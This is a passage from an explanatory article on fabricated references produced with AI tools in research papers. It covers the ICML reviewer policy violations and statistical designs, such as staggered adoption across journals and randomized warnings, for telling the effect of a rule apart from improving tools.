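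None of this shows whether authors are checking their references. Submissions could rise even as authors take more care over each paper, or fall because paper mills have moved to another server. The cap might reduce false references a little, since researchers whose papers contain them have been increasing their output unusually fast, but it would do so by limiting how many papers they post. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland warned that co-authors could get around the cap by taking turns to submit.

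Evidence from a related kind of rule, on AI use in peer review, is discouraging. In 2026, ICML let reviewers work under one of two policies, the stricter of which banned language models. It found that 398 reviewers had broken AI-use rules they had explicitly agreed to, even though they had papers of their own at stake. ICML desk-rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2 percent of all submissions. The figures do not show how many other reviewers obeyed because of the threat of rejection, and checking references is a different task from writing a review.

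### How to tell a rule's effect from better tools

A fall in false references after May 2026 would not prove that the ban worked, because the tools have also been improving. Suppose that before a rule, authors take 20 percent of their references from AI, the tool invents 20 percent of those, and someone catches 90 percent of the fakes before publication. About 0.4 percent of published references are then fake. A year later, authors take 40 percent of their references from AI, the tool invents 2 percent of those, and people catch only 75 percent of the fakes. The published rate has halved to about 0.2 percent, although checking has got worse.

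Researchers could separate the effect of a rule from the effect of better tools by studying journals that adopt the same rule at different times. For example, journal A might start screening references in January and journal B in July, while authors at both have access to the same chatbots. Suppose the rate of false references falls between the previous autumn and the spring from 0.40 to 0.15 percent at A, and from 0.40 to 0.25 percent at B. Because B has not yet started screening, its fall of 0.15 percentage points would be attributed to better tools and other changes that affect both journals. The other 0.10 points of A's fall would be the estimated effect of screening.

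That estimate assumes the two journals' rates would have changed in the same way without the rule, which is doubtful if A adopted screening because its problem was getting worse. Comparing several earlier periods would show whether the rates had been changing together. Rejected authors could also take their papers from A to B, which would raise B's rate and make the rule at A look more effective than it is. The community radio paper that cited a nonexistent article attributed to Ewart moved between journals in this way.

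To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 points, the study would need about 94,000 references from each journal in each period, or some 1,900 papers with 50 references apiece. In practice it would need more, because fake references cluster. Few journals publish that many papers in half a year, but a big publisher could easily reach that number by comparing groups of journals and introducing screening in one group before another.

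The number of fake citations in published papers would still depend on both authors' checking and editors' screening. To find out whether authors are checking more, researchers would need the manuscripts as first submitted. Publishers and conferences that already screen submissions have these manuscripts and could report each month what share contained a confirmed fake citation.

A conference could measure the effect of a warning more reliably by randomizing who sees it. Half of the authors would see a notice when they register a paper, weeks before the deadline, saying that the organizers will look up every reference and reject papers with fabricated ones. The other half would see the usual instructions, and the organizers would apply the same rule to both groups. With 20,000 submissions, as ICLR had in 2026, and fabricated references in 5 percent of the unwarned group's papers, the experiment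 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to about 4.2 percent. It would somewhat underestimate the effect because some of the unwarned group would hear about the notice from other authors.
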